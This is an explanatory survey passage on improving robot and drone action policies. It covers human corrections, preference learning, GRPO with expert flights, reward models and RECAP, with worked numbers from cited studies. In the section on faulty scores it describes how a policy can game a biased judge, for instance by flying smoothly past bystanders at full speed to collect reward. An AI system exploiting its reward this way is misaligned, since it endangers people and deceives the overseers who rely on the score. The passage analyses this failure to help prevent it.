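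Going back undoes progress, so skilled demonstrators seldom do it. In a sample from DROID, a widely used robot dataset, only 3.7% of recordings contained such a recovery. But going back is usually easier than the step itself, and it gives the robot another chance. If a robot succeeds at a step in 60% of tries and can always return to the start, its chance of failing three times in a row is 0.4³, or 6.4%. Going back would help a drone that has lined up badly with the gap between the posts, but not one that has already hit a post.

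With five hours of data, Hu and colleagues' policy hung a shirt on a hanger in 78.3% of trials. An earlier system had reached 75% with about 89 hours. The systems used different robots, so the comparison Hu and colleagues made on their own robot is more informative. There, their method needed at most half as much data as full demonstrations, and it did better than takeovers without the rule about going back. Their data budget doesn't count attempts that the policy completed unaided, although someone still had to watch them.

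### Corrections compared with the same number of demonstrations

Corrections add data, so a fair test has to give the other policy equally many extra demonstrations. *DreamVLA* (2026) includes such a test with a simulated humanoid robot, using 100 trials per task:

| Training data | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 demonstrations | 0% | 51% | 59% | 0% |
| 800 demonstrations | 0% | 54% | 57% | 0% |
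| 200 demonstrations and 600 corrections | 54% | 60% | 69% | 18% |

Quadrupling the number of demonstrations barely helped. Corrections helped most on the two tasks where imitation had failed completely, while the gain on Task 2 is small enough to be chance. The expert supplying the corrections was probably another trained policy, so the result doesn't reflect the hesitation and mistakes of a human operator.

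In *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training*, Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026) compared corrections with extra demonstrations from people operating real robot hands. Corrections again worked better than the same number of extra demonstrations on four tasks.

Ordinary demonstrations can still help a great deal before the gains level off. In *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026), success at folding clothes rose from 34% with 30 hours of demonstrations to 84% with 120 hours. Three rounds of corrections raised the success rate of a separate policy, trained on ten sub-tasks, from 58% to 93%.

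Researchers disagree about which parts of a corrected attempt to keep. *Pixel-UMI* (2026) tested policies on folding a box and hanging up a jacket. After two rounds, average progress was 79.8% for policies trained on complete corrected attempts and 69.8% for those trained only on the human-controlled parts. Complete attempts also include the steps that the policy performed well, which may outweigh the harm of including its mistakes. For a drone, the harm could easily be greater than the benefit, because the seconds before a takeover may show it speeding towards someone.

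### What a policy can wrongly learn from a correction

When an operator takes over from a robot's policy, the recording can include movements unrelated to the correction. The robot hands used by Zhu and colleagues have 20 joints each, and the operator's fingers rarely match the robot's at the moment of takeover. The first recorded movement may therefore be the operator matching the robot's pose, which the policy then learns as part of the recovery. Zhu and colleagues' system lets the operator return the robot to any point in the previous five seconds, displays both hand poses, and blends the commands over two seconds.

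This didn't work for turning a marker in the hand, because moving the fingers back doesn't put the marker back. Similarly, a drone can fly back to where it was five seconds ago, but the bystander will have moved.

People's corrections are also imperfect. *ROVE* (2026) warns that policies which imitate takeovers can learn hesitant, inefficient or mistaken behaviour, particularly on humanoid robots, which are hard to control. According to *BEE* (2026), corrections tend to be reliable in some dimensions and variable in others. Suppose a pilot repeatedly moves a drone away from a bystander. Across these corrections, the sideways shift has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, while the change in altitude has one of 0.5 metres because the pilot doesn't care about it. *BEE* weights each dimension by the inverse of its variance, so the sideways shift would count 25 times as much, whereas the ordinary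 SFT loss would weight both equally.

### Choosing the better of two flights

Comparing two recordings takes no piloting skill. Suppose flights A and B both pass left of the first post and right of the second, and end in the right place. In A the drone slows to 0.5 m/s beside a bystander, and in B it passes at 2 m/s. Both flights would pass a test of success, but the owner prefers A.

The Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to describe such choices, gives each flight a hidden score *r* and assumes that

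$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}=\sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The owner chooses A over B 73% of the time if A scores one point more, and 95% of the time if A scores three points more. The model therefore allows for some inconsistent choices.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPE*, train a robot policy on such choices without first learning a separate scoring model. They adapted direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for training language models, to whole trajectories. The score of a flight is how much more likely the policy has become to produce it, compared with a frozen copy from the end of SFT, π_ref. This gives the loss

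$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\right]\right)$$

where π(A) is the product of the probabilities of all the actions in flight A, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes in those probabilities.

At the start of training, the policy and its frozen copy are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1, and training raises the total log-probability of A's fifty actions by 4 and lowers the total for B's actions by 6. The bracket is then 10, the model's probability that A is preferred rises to σ(1) = 0.73, and the loss falls to 0.31.

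The loss would fall by the same amount if A's log-probability dropped by 2 and B's by 12. The policy would then be less likely to fly either route, and the loss has no term for what the policy does instead.

The comparison also doesn't show that the five slow frames were the reason for the choice. Where the two flights contain the same images and actions, their terms cancel. But no two real flights match exactly, and if A also happened to be half a metre higher, training would push the policy to fly higher. *STARE-VLA* (2025) calls this problem ambiguity about credit, and reduces it by comparing attempts stage by stage.

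A choice between two flights gives at most one bit of information. If any of 32 features could explain the owner's preferences, identifying the right one would take at least five comparisons, whereas an explanation such as "too fast beside her" might identify it in one sentence. A choice also doesn't show whether the preferred flight was acceptable, since both may have been dangerous.

### What preference training has achieved

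Zhang, Zheng and colleagues had OpenVLA, after SFT, attempt each task many times, ranked the attempts, and trained it further on pairs of high-ranked and low-ranked attempts. In 300 real-robot trials across 30 tasks, their policy succeeded in 50.3%, compared with 32.3% for SFT alone and 39.3% for preferences applied to single steps. Part of the gain over SFT may come from extra experience, because their policy trained on its own new attempts and the SFT policy did not.

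In another real-robot test, they changed only what the ranking rewarded:

| Training | Collision rate | Average steps | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 53.3% | 142 | 34.6% |
| Ranked for safety | 29.8% | 146 | 54.3% |
| Ranked for efficiency | 58.5% | 126 | 51.7% |
| Ranked for completing the task | 38.6% | 132 | 58.5% |

The policies trained on rankings for safety and for efficiency succeeded about equally often, but one collided half as much as the other. Preferences can therefore teach a policy how to do a task and what to avoid, separately from the task's goal. In simulation, ranking attempts by the full score also worked better than pairing any successful attempt with any failed one, raising average success from 34.6% to 43.1%.

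However, people did not rank these attempts, because human ranking was too expensive. A language model wrote cost functions for each stage of a task, and the ranking combined these with whether the attempt succeeded and how likely the policy was to produce it. *NORA-1.5* (2025) also generates its preferences automatically, partly from how close an action is to the expert's. It reports improvements in simulation over supervised training, but closeness to a demonstration adds no information about what people want beyond what the demonstration already provides.

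*VL-DPO* (2026) includes human preferences between paths for self-driving cars. Training on preferences alone helped less than imitating the path that people rated highest. Combining the two worked best, perhaps because imitation keeps the preferred path likely while the comparisons make the alternatives less likely. Training on preferences generated by an image-and-text model scored 7.44 on a measure based on human ratings, and adding imitation raised the score to 8.16. Imitation combined with human preferences scored 8.01. People had supplied only three pairs per scene, some of them noisy, whereas the model generated up to eleven.

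In simulated pick-and-place tasks, Liu and colleagues found that preference optimisation did worse than PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm they compared with SFT. They suspect that their reward was too sparse to distinguish good attempts from mediocre ones, and that the fixed set of training attempts differed from what the policy encountered when acting. Because they inferred the preferences from that reward, the experiment shows little about how well human judgements of how a robot does a task would work.

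Comparisons are also harder to collect for robots. A chatbot can answer the same question twice, but a robot's first attempt changes the scene. By the drone's second flight, the wind and the bystander's position will have changed. *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) identifies this irreversibility as one obstacle to transferring methods from language models to robots.

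### Spoken corrections and labelled steps

A person can also correct a robot by talking to it. In *Hi Robot*, Shi, Ichter and colleagues (2025) built a system that accepts remarks such as "that's not trash" while the robot is clearing a table. An image-and-text model uses the scene and the conversation to write a short command, such as "pick up the lettuce", and a π0 policy carries it out. The first model writes a new command every second, or immediately when someone speaks.

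The training data came from ordinary demonstrations with more detailed labels:

1. People teleoperated the robot, and the recordings initially had only a general label such as "make a sandwich".
2. The team divided each recording into skills lasting one to three seconds and labelled each one.
3. A large image-and-text model received the images and the label, and invented something a user might have said to prompt that skill, such as "Can you add some lettuce for me?"
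4. The command-writing model learned to produce the skill label from the images and the invented remark, and the policy learned to produce the movements from the label.

Both parts of the system are trained with ordinary supervised losses. Its commands matched what the user wanted over 40% more often than those of GPT-4o, a general-purpose model not trained on the robot data, across three kinds of task with 20 trials of each. A plain π0 policy didn't react to remarks made during the task. A version trained on the invented remarks, but without the separate command-writing step, still often cleared everything off the table when asked to remove only some of the items.

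Without the invented remarks, the system ignored "this is not trash" and put pickles in the sandwich of someone who had ruled them out. When a person rather than the model wrote the commands, the robot made almost no errors, so most of the remaining failures came from choosing the wrong step.

Like the clause labels that Zhou and colleagues used for drones, step labels show which part of a recording goes with which words. Annotators have to add a label every few seconds, though making a spoken remark takes almost no effort. The invented remarks can mislead because they are a model's guess at how people talk, and step labels can mislead because annotators may not label the manner of a movement. A remark also can't make a policy use a skill it lacks, such as flying slowly if no pilot ever did.

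### Saying why

A takeover, like a demonstration, can have several explanations. If a pilot slows the drone beside a bystander near the second post, the reason could be the bystander or the post. In *OopsieRecover*, Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026) ask the person making the correction to explain it briefly, for example "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate". The explanation identifies what mattered, and the movement shows what that means in practice.

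An image-and-text model turns the two into a small program with the form

$$C = C_{\text{gate}}\,\big(C_{\text{correction}}+\lambda\,C_{\text{task}}\big)$$

The gate is 1 when the correction applies and 0 otherwise. For the drone, the gate could be 1 within three metres of a person, and the correction cost could be the drone's speed. The task cost keeps the drone moving towards its goal, since hovering would otherwise have the lowest cost. The system checks the proposed program against all the recorded corrections of the same kind. When the robot is running, its unchanged policy proposes several actions. The system predicts the result of each and chooses the one with the lowest cost.

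With five to eight corrections per task, this method achieved 61.0% average task progress on real robots, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. The corrections also carried over to new positions, objects and scenes. This suggests that explaining a correction can replace many examples, at least when the explanation concerns distances and angles that a program can measure.

But the program can also spread a mistake more widely than a recorded movement would. The system steps in when the cost reaches the lowest level seen just before any takeover of that kind, so one nervous pilot who took over much too early could make the drone overcautious near everyone. People may also give an incomplete reason, such as "too close", which doesn't specify a distance.

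### Using failed attempts

Engineers usually discard failed attempts before SFT. *Imagining Recovery* (2026), for example, left out recordings that failed a quality check and trained the policy only on clean, undisturbed examples of picking, placing and pushing. This is sensible with the ordinary loss, which makes every recorded action more likely, so training on a flight into a post makes the policy more likely to fly into posts.

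A label can make part of such a recording useful. Suppose the drone passes the first post correctly but clips the second at frame 40, and a reviewer labels frame 31 as the start of the drift. Engineers can keep the first 30 frames for SFT. They can also use the whole flight as the rejected half of a comparison, as GRAPE does with failed attempts.

The right correction also depends on why the drone hit the post. If a gust pushed it, its actions may have been reasonable, and discouraging them would be a mistake. A collision caused by confusing left and right would call for different training data. Reviewers need to look carefully for the frame where the error occurred, because it often comes well before its effect is visible.

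A failure label doesn't include the right action. So in *PACER* (2026), which trains a robot to take computers apart, an operator demonstrates a correction right after each qualifying failure or near miss. The demonstration starts from the state the robot left behind. *ALOE* (2026) uses a similar procedure. It stores the failed attempts along with the corrections, and its reward-based method can learn from both.

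Some companies now sell this kind of labelling. In *The data gap that's holding back robotics*, Davison quotes a manager at Scale AI, a data supplier, who describes labelling each movement's purpose, its steps and where it failed. The company presents this as an advantage over larger, less detailed datasets, but the article gives no figures for how much the labels improve a policy.

### Touch and force

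Some information, such as contact force, is missing from a recording because nobody could see it. When a robot pushes a plug into a socket and the plug sticks, the arm stops moving while the force keeps rising. The video and joint positions look almost the same at 2 newtons as at 20. If the parts give way by one millimetre for every 10 newtons, a position error of one millimetre changes the force by 10 newtons, which is the difference between light contact and a firm push.

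A larger gap between where the arm is and where it was told to go often means a harder push, so recordings of the commanded position provide some information about force. Force and touch sensors measure contact more directly. RH20T, a dataset of more than 110,000 robot recordings of tasks such as cutting vegetables and plugging in USB cables, includes force, touch and sound. Hao-Shu Fang, who led its development, told Davison that such data lets a model learn when contact begins, how it develops and how to adjust.

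The evidence that force data helps is weaker than the physical argument for it. *FOMI* (2026) describes a force-feedback interface for demonstrating contact tasks. Policies trained on 25 demonstrations recorded without a robot succeeded in 42.0% of trials, and those trained on 100 succeeded in 78.4%. Policies trained on 25 teleoperated demonstrations succeeded in 70.5%, but each of those demonstrations took more than twice as long to record. These results show that people can collect useful contact data quickly, but they don't isolate the contribution of force. That would require training the same policy on the same demonstrations without the force readings.

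### Which signals need a different loss

Corrections, step labels and invented user remarks all work with the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss, as DAgger's recovery examples do. Force readings can also be added as an input to the policy. Where these signals improve a policy, the earlier limit came from the data rather than from supervised fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues argue this about their own results, which they obtained without changing the loss.

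Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can use some of what Chen and colleagues call weak supervision of intent. If pilots take over whenever the drone passes someone too fast, the new recordings include the cautious flying that the old ones lacked. The loss still doesn't weight those moments more heavily, though engineers can sample them more often. Comparisons and complete failed attempts also show behaviour to avoid, which SFT can't learn from because its loss can only make recorded behaviour more likely.

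| Signal | Question it answers | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | What should the robot do in the trouble it gets into? | A skilled operator watching every attempt | The policy may copy hesitation and irrelevant movements |
| Comparison | Which of two attempts is better? | Two similar attempts and a brief judgement | It doesn't identify what made one better |
| Spoken correction | What should the robot do differently now? | A sentence, and a model trained to interpret it | The robot must already have the skill |
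| Step labels | What is the robot doing at this moment? | Annotation every few seconds | Annotators may leave out the manner |
| Stated reason | Why was the behaviour wrong, and when does that apply? | A sentence with each correction | Vague or incomplete reasons can spread a mistake |
| Labelled failure | Where and why did the attempt go wrong? | Careful review of each recording | It doesn't supply the right action |
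| Touch and force | When did contact begin, and how hard was it? | Extra sensors on the robot or interface | The benefit of the readings themselves is hard to isolate |

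## Training on rewards and automated judges

SFT needs someone to supply the right action, while reinforcement fine-tuning needs only a score for what the policy did, so it can learn from failed attempts as well as successful ones. If a program or a model gives the score, nobody has to watch the attempts. The result then depends on whether the score reflects what the owner wants and whether the policy ever does anything that earns a good score.

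### From a score to a weight update

For the flight between the posts, reinforcement fine-tuning could work as follows:

1. Engineers train a starting policy on demonstrations with SFT.
2. The policy flies the same instruction several times, usually in a simulator. The computer samples each action from the policy's probabilities, so the flights differ.
3. A program, a model or a person scores each flight.
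4. The computer compares each score with the score it would have expected from this policy. The difference is the advantage.
5. The computer changes the weights so that actions from flights with a positive advantage become more likely and actions from the others become less likely.
6. The updated policy makes new flights, and the cycle repeats.

The computer can't calculate directly how the weights affect the score, because the simulator and the scoring come in between. But it can calculate how they affect the probability of each action. In its simplest form, the loss for a flight τ with advantage Â is

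$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\hat{A}(\tau)\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, I)$$

This is the SFT loss multiplied by a weight. In SFT the actions come from a pilot and every weight is 1, whereas here they come from the policy and the weight can be negative.

### What a score can measure

| Score | What it measures | Example for the drone | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success reward | Whether the attempt met a fixed condition | 1 if the drone ends beyond the second post, otherwise 0 | It ignores everything outside the condition |
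| Progress or value estimate | How close the attempt is to success | Predicted number of steps left | It can discourage useful detours |
| Safety cost | How much danger the attempt involved | Number of frames within two metres of a person | It covers only the dangers someone listed |
| Reward-model score | Overall quality, according to a trained or prompted model | 0 to 10 for how well the flight fits the instruction | The model can be wrong |

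Progress rewards help when success is rare. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, trained a simulated arm to open a drawer with the reward

$$r = \big(1-\tanh(5d)\big) + 2f$$

where *d* is the distance from the gripper to the handle and *f* is how far the drawer is open, from 0 to 1. With the drawer closed, a gripper 20 cm from the handle earns 0.24 and one 2 cm away earns 0.90, so the policy gets some guidance before it has ever opened the drawer. Opening the drawer almost fully earns 5. *VLA-RL* (2025) instead uses a learned model to score progress, and reports that attempts gradually became shorter when training went well.

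Engineers can subtract a safety cost from the reward, but then a large enough reward can pay for dangerous behaviour. Suppose a fast flight past a bystander earns 9 and has a cost of 1, while a cautious flight earns 6 and has a cost of 0. If each unit of cost subtracts 2 points, the fast flight still wins by 7 to 6. The alternative is to set a limit on the average cost:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C(\tau)] \le c$$

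A common way to enforce the limit is to keep raising the penalty per unit of cost while the average cost is above *c*. This still allows some violations. If the cost is 1 for any flight that comes too close to someone and *c* is 0.01, one flight in a hundred may do so. An owner who wants no such flights needs a separate safeguard, such as a controller that overrides the policy near people.

### Comparing attempts within a group

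PPO, the algorithm that Liu and colleagues compared with SFT, usually trains a second network to predict the expected score. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), first developed for mathematical reasoning in language models, uses the average of a group of attempts at the same task. For attempt *i* with score Rᵢ,

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma+\epsilon}$$

where μ is the group's mean score, σ is its standard deviation, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

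If two of eight flights succeed and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the weights, even if one of the failed flights almost succeeded.

| Success rate of the policy | Chance that a group of eight has no effect |
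|---|---|
| 1% | 92% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 99% | 92% |

*Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) describes training with groups of eight and discarding these uninformative groups. On LIBERO's Object suite, the researchers stopped after 20 training steps instead of 50 because nearly every group had begun to succeed, and finding one with mixed scores took a long time.

*Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another way to learn from failed attempts. An image-and-text model writes a new instruction for an attempt and assigns the rewards. If a drone was told to pass left of a post but passed right, the flight could become an example of following "pass right". The method depends on the model describing the flight correctly, and it can't provide an example of an S-shaped route if the drone never flew one.

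GRPO gives every action in a flight the same advantage. If a drone passes the first post and hits the second, training makes the good actions at the first post less likely too. Over many flights this error should shrink, because those actions also occur in successful flights.

### The experiment of Chen and colleagues

Chen and colleagues used GRPO to train a drone policy to follow instructions that specify more than a destination. They started from OpenVLA-OFT after SFT on UAV-Flow and trained it in a simulator with detailed scenes and a model of how the drone moves.

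The easy tasks added a small requirement to familiar instructions, such as approaching an object quickly or passing an obstacle on its safer side. The difficult tasks required skills that the original instructions rarely covered, such as S-shaped bypassing and flying under or over an object. Other tasks in the simulator included circling an object and landing precisely.

A language model scored each complete flight for how well it fit the instruction. To check the scores, certified pilots independently rated 10,000 flights made during training. Chen and colleagues report a high rate of agreement, counting a score as correct if it fell within a set tolerance of the pilots' average rating. They give neither the rate nor the tolerance, so it's hard to tell how accurate the model's scores were.

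They expected random exploration to find few good flights on the difficult tasks, so they added one expert flight to every group. A program with fixed rules generated it from the instruction. They call this method expert-guided GRPO (EG-GRPO). It maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|\tau_i|}\sum_{t}\min\!\Big(r_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_{i,t},\,1-\delta,\,1+\delta)\,\hat{A}_i\Big)$$

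averaged over groups, where G is the number of flights in a group, |τᵢ| is the number of steps in flight *i*, and r is the probability of an action under the updated policy divided by its probability before the update. Clipping limits how much one round of training can change the policy. If δ were 0.2, for example, raising a good action's probability from 0.10 to more than 0.12 would bring no further benefit in that round.

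| Policy | Easy: success | Easy: intent score | Difficult: success | Difficult: intent score | Overall: success | Overall: intent score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 after SFT | 41.2% | 6.15 | 22.8% | 4.47 | 32.0% | 5.31 |
| OpenVLA-OFT after SFT | 33.5% | 5.19 | 18.7% | 3.81 | 26.1% | 4.50 |
| OpenVLA-OFT after EG-GRPO | 68.2% | 8.28 | 43.1% | 6.20 | 55.6% | 7.24 |

Overall success was 2.13 times that of the same model after SFT and 1.74 times that of π0, the better of the two SFT policies. On the difficult tasks, ordinary GRPO without expert flights reached 26.4% success and an intent score of 4.66, so adding the expert flights accounted for 16.7 of the 24.4 percentage points gained in success on those tasks.

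### What the expert flight teaches

Suppose a group contains seven flights that score 0 and an expert flight that scores 10. The mean is 1.25 and the standard deviation is about 3.31. The advantage is about −0.38 for each failed flight and about 2.65 for the expert flight. Without the expert flight, every score would be 0 and the group would have no effect.

The only positive signal in this group is to imitate the expert. At the start of the update, r equals 1 and has the same gradient as the log-probability. The expert flight therefore pushes the weights in the same direction as an SFT step on that flight, with its gradient multiplied by 2.65. The seven failures push the policy away from the actions it just took, but they don't show which actions would have been better.

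But groups of zeros were probably not typical, because the SFT policy's average intent score on the difficult tasks was 3.81. The next table uses seven invented scores that average about 3.81 and shows their advantages with and without an expert flight that scores 10.

| Score | Advantage without the expert | Advantage with the expert |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (two flights) | −1.13 | −1.03 |
| 3 | −0.52 | −0.64 |
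| 4 (two flights) | 0.09 | −0.25 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| 7 | 1.91 | 0.93 |
| 10 (expert) | | 2.11 |

Here the policy still learns from its own best flight, but the expert has more than twice as much influence. The expert also raises the standard, so flights scoring 4 go from slightly encouraged to discouraged. In groups like this, EG-GRPO combines imitation with learning from the policy's own attempts.

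The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the expert flights and how much from reinforcement fine-tuning, because Chen and colleagues didn't train an SFT policy on those flights. Their SFT data rarely included S-shaped bypassing, while the expert program could produce it on request, so SFT on the expert flights might have achieved much of the gain. If it had, the experiment would support their complaint about scarce demonstrations more than their complaint about the SFT loss. Ordinary GRPO used no expert flights, so its 7.7-point improvement on the difficult tasks is better evidence for reinforcement fine-tuning itself.

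Another problem is that the intent score comes from the same judge that provided the training reward, so the trained policy should score better even where the judge is wrong. Having pilots rate the finished policies without knowing which one flew would have been a more independent test. But the success rate also rose, so it is unlikely that the policy only learned to exploit the judge.

Chen and colleagues also flew the trained policy on a real drone without further training. It carried out several instructions, including an S-shaped bypass and an approach at a specified speed, but these were demonstrations with no reported success rates. In simulation, 56.9% of attempts at the difficult tasks still failed.

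### Finding a target on a map

Cai, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FlightGPT*, used GRPO for a different drone problem. Their model receives a city map, marked with the drone's position and known landmarks, and a description of a target. It writes out its reasoning and predicts the target's coordinates, and a separate planner flies the drone there. The reward has three parts, each worth up to 1:

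- The goal reward is 1 if the predicted location is within 20 metres of the target. It declines gradually to about 0.55 at 80 metres and is zero beyond that.
- The landmark reward measures the overlap between the predicted and actual outlines of a landmark.
- The format reward checks that the answer contains the required parts in the right form.

An answer that is wrong about everything can still earn 1 out of 3 for correct formatting. This matters less in GRPO once every answer in a group has the right format, because the format reward then raises each score and the group mean by the same amount and cancels out. None of the three parts of the reward measures collisions, speed or distance from people.

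The table gives the share of flights that stopped within 20 metres of the target.

| Training of the 7-billion-parameter model | Familiar places | Unfamiliar places (validation) | Unfamiliar places (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None on this task | 4.7% | 5.5% | 4.6% |
| SFT only | 10.3% | 10.5% | 11.2% |
| Reinforcement fine-tuning only | 13.3% | 12.9% | 19.8% |
| Both | 17.6% | 14.7% | 21.2% |

Cai and colleagues conclude that SFT alone generalises poorly, but their SFT policy had a low success rate everywhere and did slightly better in unfamiliar places than in familiar ones. The comparison also favours reinforcement fine-tuning, which used 4,758 examples to SFT's 1,872. A larger model wrote the SFT examples, which were then filtered and corrected.

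Adding SFT before reinforcement fine-tuning raised the final test score by only 1.4 points. However, it made training faster, and GPT-4o rated the resulting explanations as more complete and coherent. The untrained model already succeeded about 5% of the time, which may explain why reinforcement fine-tuning could work without SFT. The training also used saved maps and scored only the answers, which is much easier than having the policy control every movement of a flight.

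### Practice in place of demonstrations

For simulated robot arms, reinforcement learning can replace most of the demonstrations. In *SimpleVLA-RL*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2025) began with SFT on one demonstration per task, which gave a success rate of 17.3% in one comparison. Reinforcement fine-tuning with a success reward raised this to 91.7%, above the 86.5% from SFT on the full set of demonstrations. In *RLinf-VLA*, GRPO similarly raised OpenVLA-OFT's success rate across LIBERO from 42.1% to 98.1%.

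These results show how few demonstrations a policy may need, but they are weaker evidence of a limit on what SFT can achieve. In Fei and colleagues' tests, OpenVLA-OFT trained on plenty of demonstrations reached 97.1% on the original LIBERO tasks. Success is also easy to score in a simulator, because the program has the exact position of every object.

*Scaling by Diversified Experience for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that SimpleVLA-RL performed poorly at folding a shirt and that its training sometimes became unstable. The comparison comes from a team with a competing method, and SimpleVLA-RL doesn't officially support the flow-matching models that many recent robots use.

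Shi, Chen and colleagues tested whether simulated practice helps real robots. Their method, RL-Co, has two stages. The policy first learns by SFT from 20 to 50 real demonstrations per task and 1,000 simulated ones. It then practises in the simulator while continuing to imitate the real demonstrations:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\text{real demonstrations})$$

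The second term limits how far the policy can adapt to peculiarities of the simulator. The table gives success rates on a real arm.

| Training | OpenVLA, average of four tasks | π0.5, average of four tasks | π0.5, opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on real demonstrations | 9.1% | 26.7% | 0% |
| SFT on real and simulated demonstrations | 40.0% | 45.9% | 10% |
| RL-Co | 64.0% | 66.1% | 65% |

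The averages combine very different results across tasks. With RL-Co, π0.5 closed the drawer in every trial, but it pushed the cube named in the instruction in only 18.3% of trials. The team also tested only one trained copy of each policy, with ten drawer trials in each of two sessions.

Shi, Chen and colleagues ran a control that Chen and colleagues did not. They used a policy trained by reinforcement learning to collect simulated attempts at opening the drawer, then trained another policy on those attempts with SFT. The second policy succeeded in 20% of real trials, compared with 65% for RL-Co, which had a similar amount of simulated data. In a similar test of picking and placing, SFT on an expert's attempts reached 75.0% and RL-Co reached 81.3%, a difference of about two trials in a session of 32.

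Better data therefore accounted for much of the benefit on the pick-and-place task but little of it on the drawer task. This is probably because RL-Co kept collecting attempts as its policy changed, so the policy was trained to recover from its own latest mistakes, while a fixed dataset contains another policy's mistakes. The control doesn't fully separate the effect of the loss from that of the data, but it does show that training a policy to copy a successful one can work much less well than training it on its own attempts.

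### Telling the policy which actions were good

The robotics company Physical Intelligence used scores in a way that keeps the supervised loss. *π∗0.6* describes a method called RECAP, which learns from demonstrations, the policy's own attempts on real robots, and human corrections:

1. The robot attempts a task. People record whether it succeeded and may take over to correct it.
2. A second network, the value function, learns from all the data to predict how many steps remain until success. It outputs probabilities for 201 ranges of values.
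3. The computer calculates whether each action led to faster or slower progress than the value function predicted, and labels the action as good or bad.
4. The policy trains on all the actions with an ordinary supervised loss, but receives the label as an extra input.
5. When the robot is working, the input is always set to "good".

Suppose the value function predicts that a robot needs 40 more steps, and ten steps later it predicts 25 more. The total is now 35, so the actions in between saved five steps and have a positive advantage. If the prediction had stayed at 40, those actions would have wasted ten steps. Unlike the group advantage in GRPO, this estimate can label parts of the same attempt differently.

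Training on a failed attempt no longer teaches the policy simply to repeat it, because the policy learns that those actions go with the "bad" label. Engineers can also exaggerate the effect of the label:

$$\hat{\pi}(a\mid o,I)\ \propto\ \pi(a\mid o,I)\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid o,I,\text{good})}{\pi(a\mid o,I)}\right)^{\beta}$$

If one of two possible actions has a probability of 0.3 overall and 0.6 given the label "good", its probability becomes 0.6 with β = 1 and 0.84 with β = 2.

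On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the number of tasks completed in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate. The robots made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. These runs are stronger evidence of practical reliability than success rates in a simulator. But RECAP began with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. It also used human corrections, so the gains don't measure the effect of the rewards alone.

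RECAP makes the distinction between SFT and reinforcement learning less sharp. Its policy still learns by predicting recorded actions, but each action now has a label for how well it worked out. If that label comes from a value function that counts the steps to completion, it would treat slowing down beside a bystander as lost time, unless the training outcomes also penalised flying too fast there.

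### When the score is wrong

Errors in a score may be random or systematic. Suppose eight flights are equally good, but a judge gives seven of them a 7 and one an 8. GRPO divides each score's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, which is small here, so the flight that scored 8 gets an advantage of 2.65. The expert flight that scored 10 against seven zeros got the same advantage, so a trivial scoring error can influence one update as much as a perfect flight does.

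Random errors partly cancel over many groups because they favour a different flight each time, but systematic errors don't. If the judge always adds a point for smooth movement and doesn't detect bystanders, the policy can raise its score by flying smoothly past people at full speed. Further training would make this behaviour more consistent, and the average score would keep rising.

Random errors also inflate the scores of flights that engineers select for scoring highly. If the scores of eight equally good flights have random errors with a standard deviation of one point, the highest score will be about 1.4 points too high on average. Scoring the selected flights again with a different judge would reveal this inflation and some systematic errors, provided the two judges don't tend to make the same mistakes.

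One common safeguard penalises the policy for behaving too differently from the starting policy. Chen and colleagues removed this penalty so that the drone could discover new manoeuvres. Removing it is reasonable when the starting policy usually fails, but it takes away some protection against a faulty judge. RL-Co's imitation of real demonstrations serves a similar purpose to the penalty and may preserve habits that nobody thought to score. For example, if the pilots always kept a comfortable distance from people, the imitation term would discourage the policy from moving closer.

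### Simulators and crashes

Practicing on a real drone can damage it or hurt someone. One GRPO update described in *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* used 512 simulated attempts. If a drone crashed in 1% of real flights, an update of that size would cause about five crashes. Exploration raises the risk because the policy has to try unusual actions to find better ones.

Simulated flights can't injure anyone, but they take time to compute. Chen and colleagues ran the physics and the policy at the same time on different processors, which cut the time to collect flights from about 15 to 8.5 minutes per training step. At that rate, collecting flights for a hundred steps would take about 14 hours.

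The larger difficulty is that simulation differs from the real world. When Shi, Chen and colleagues removed all real demonstrations from RL-Co, the policy succeeded in only 6.3% of real pick-and-place trials. Heavily varying the simulated table and background raised the success rate to 10.9%, still without real demonstrations. During RL-Co training, real success generally rose with simulated success, but the correlation was imperfect.

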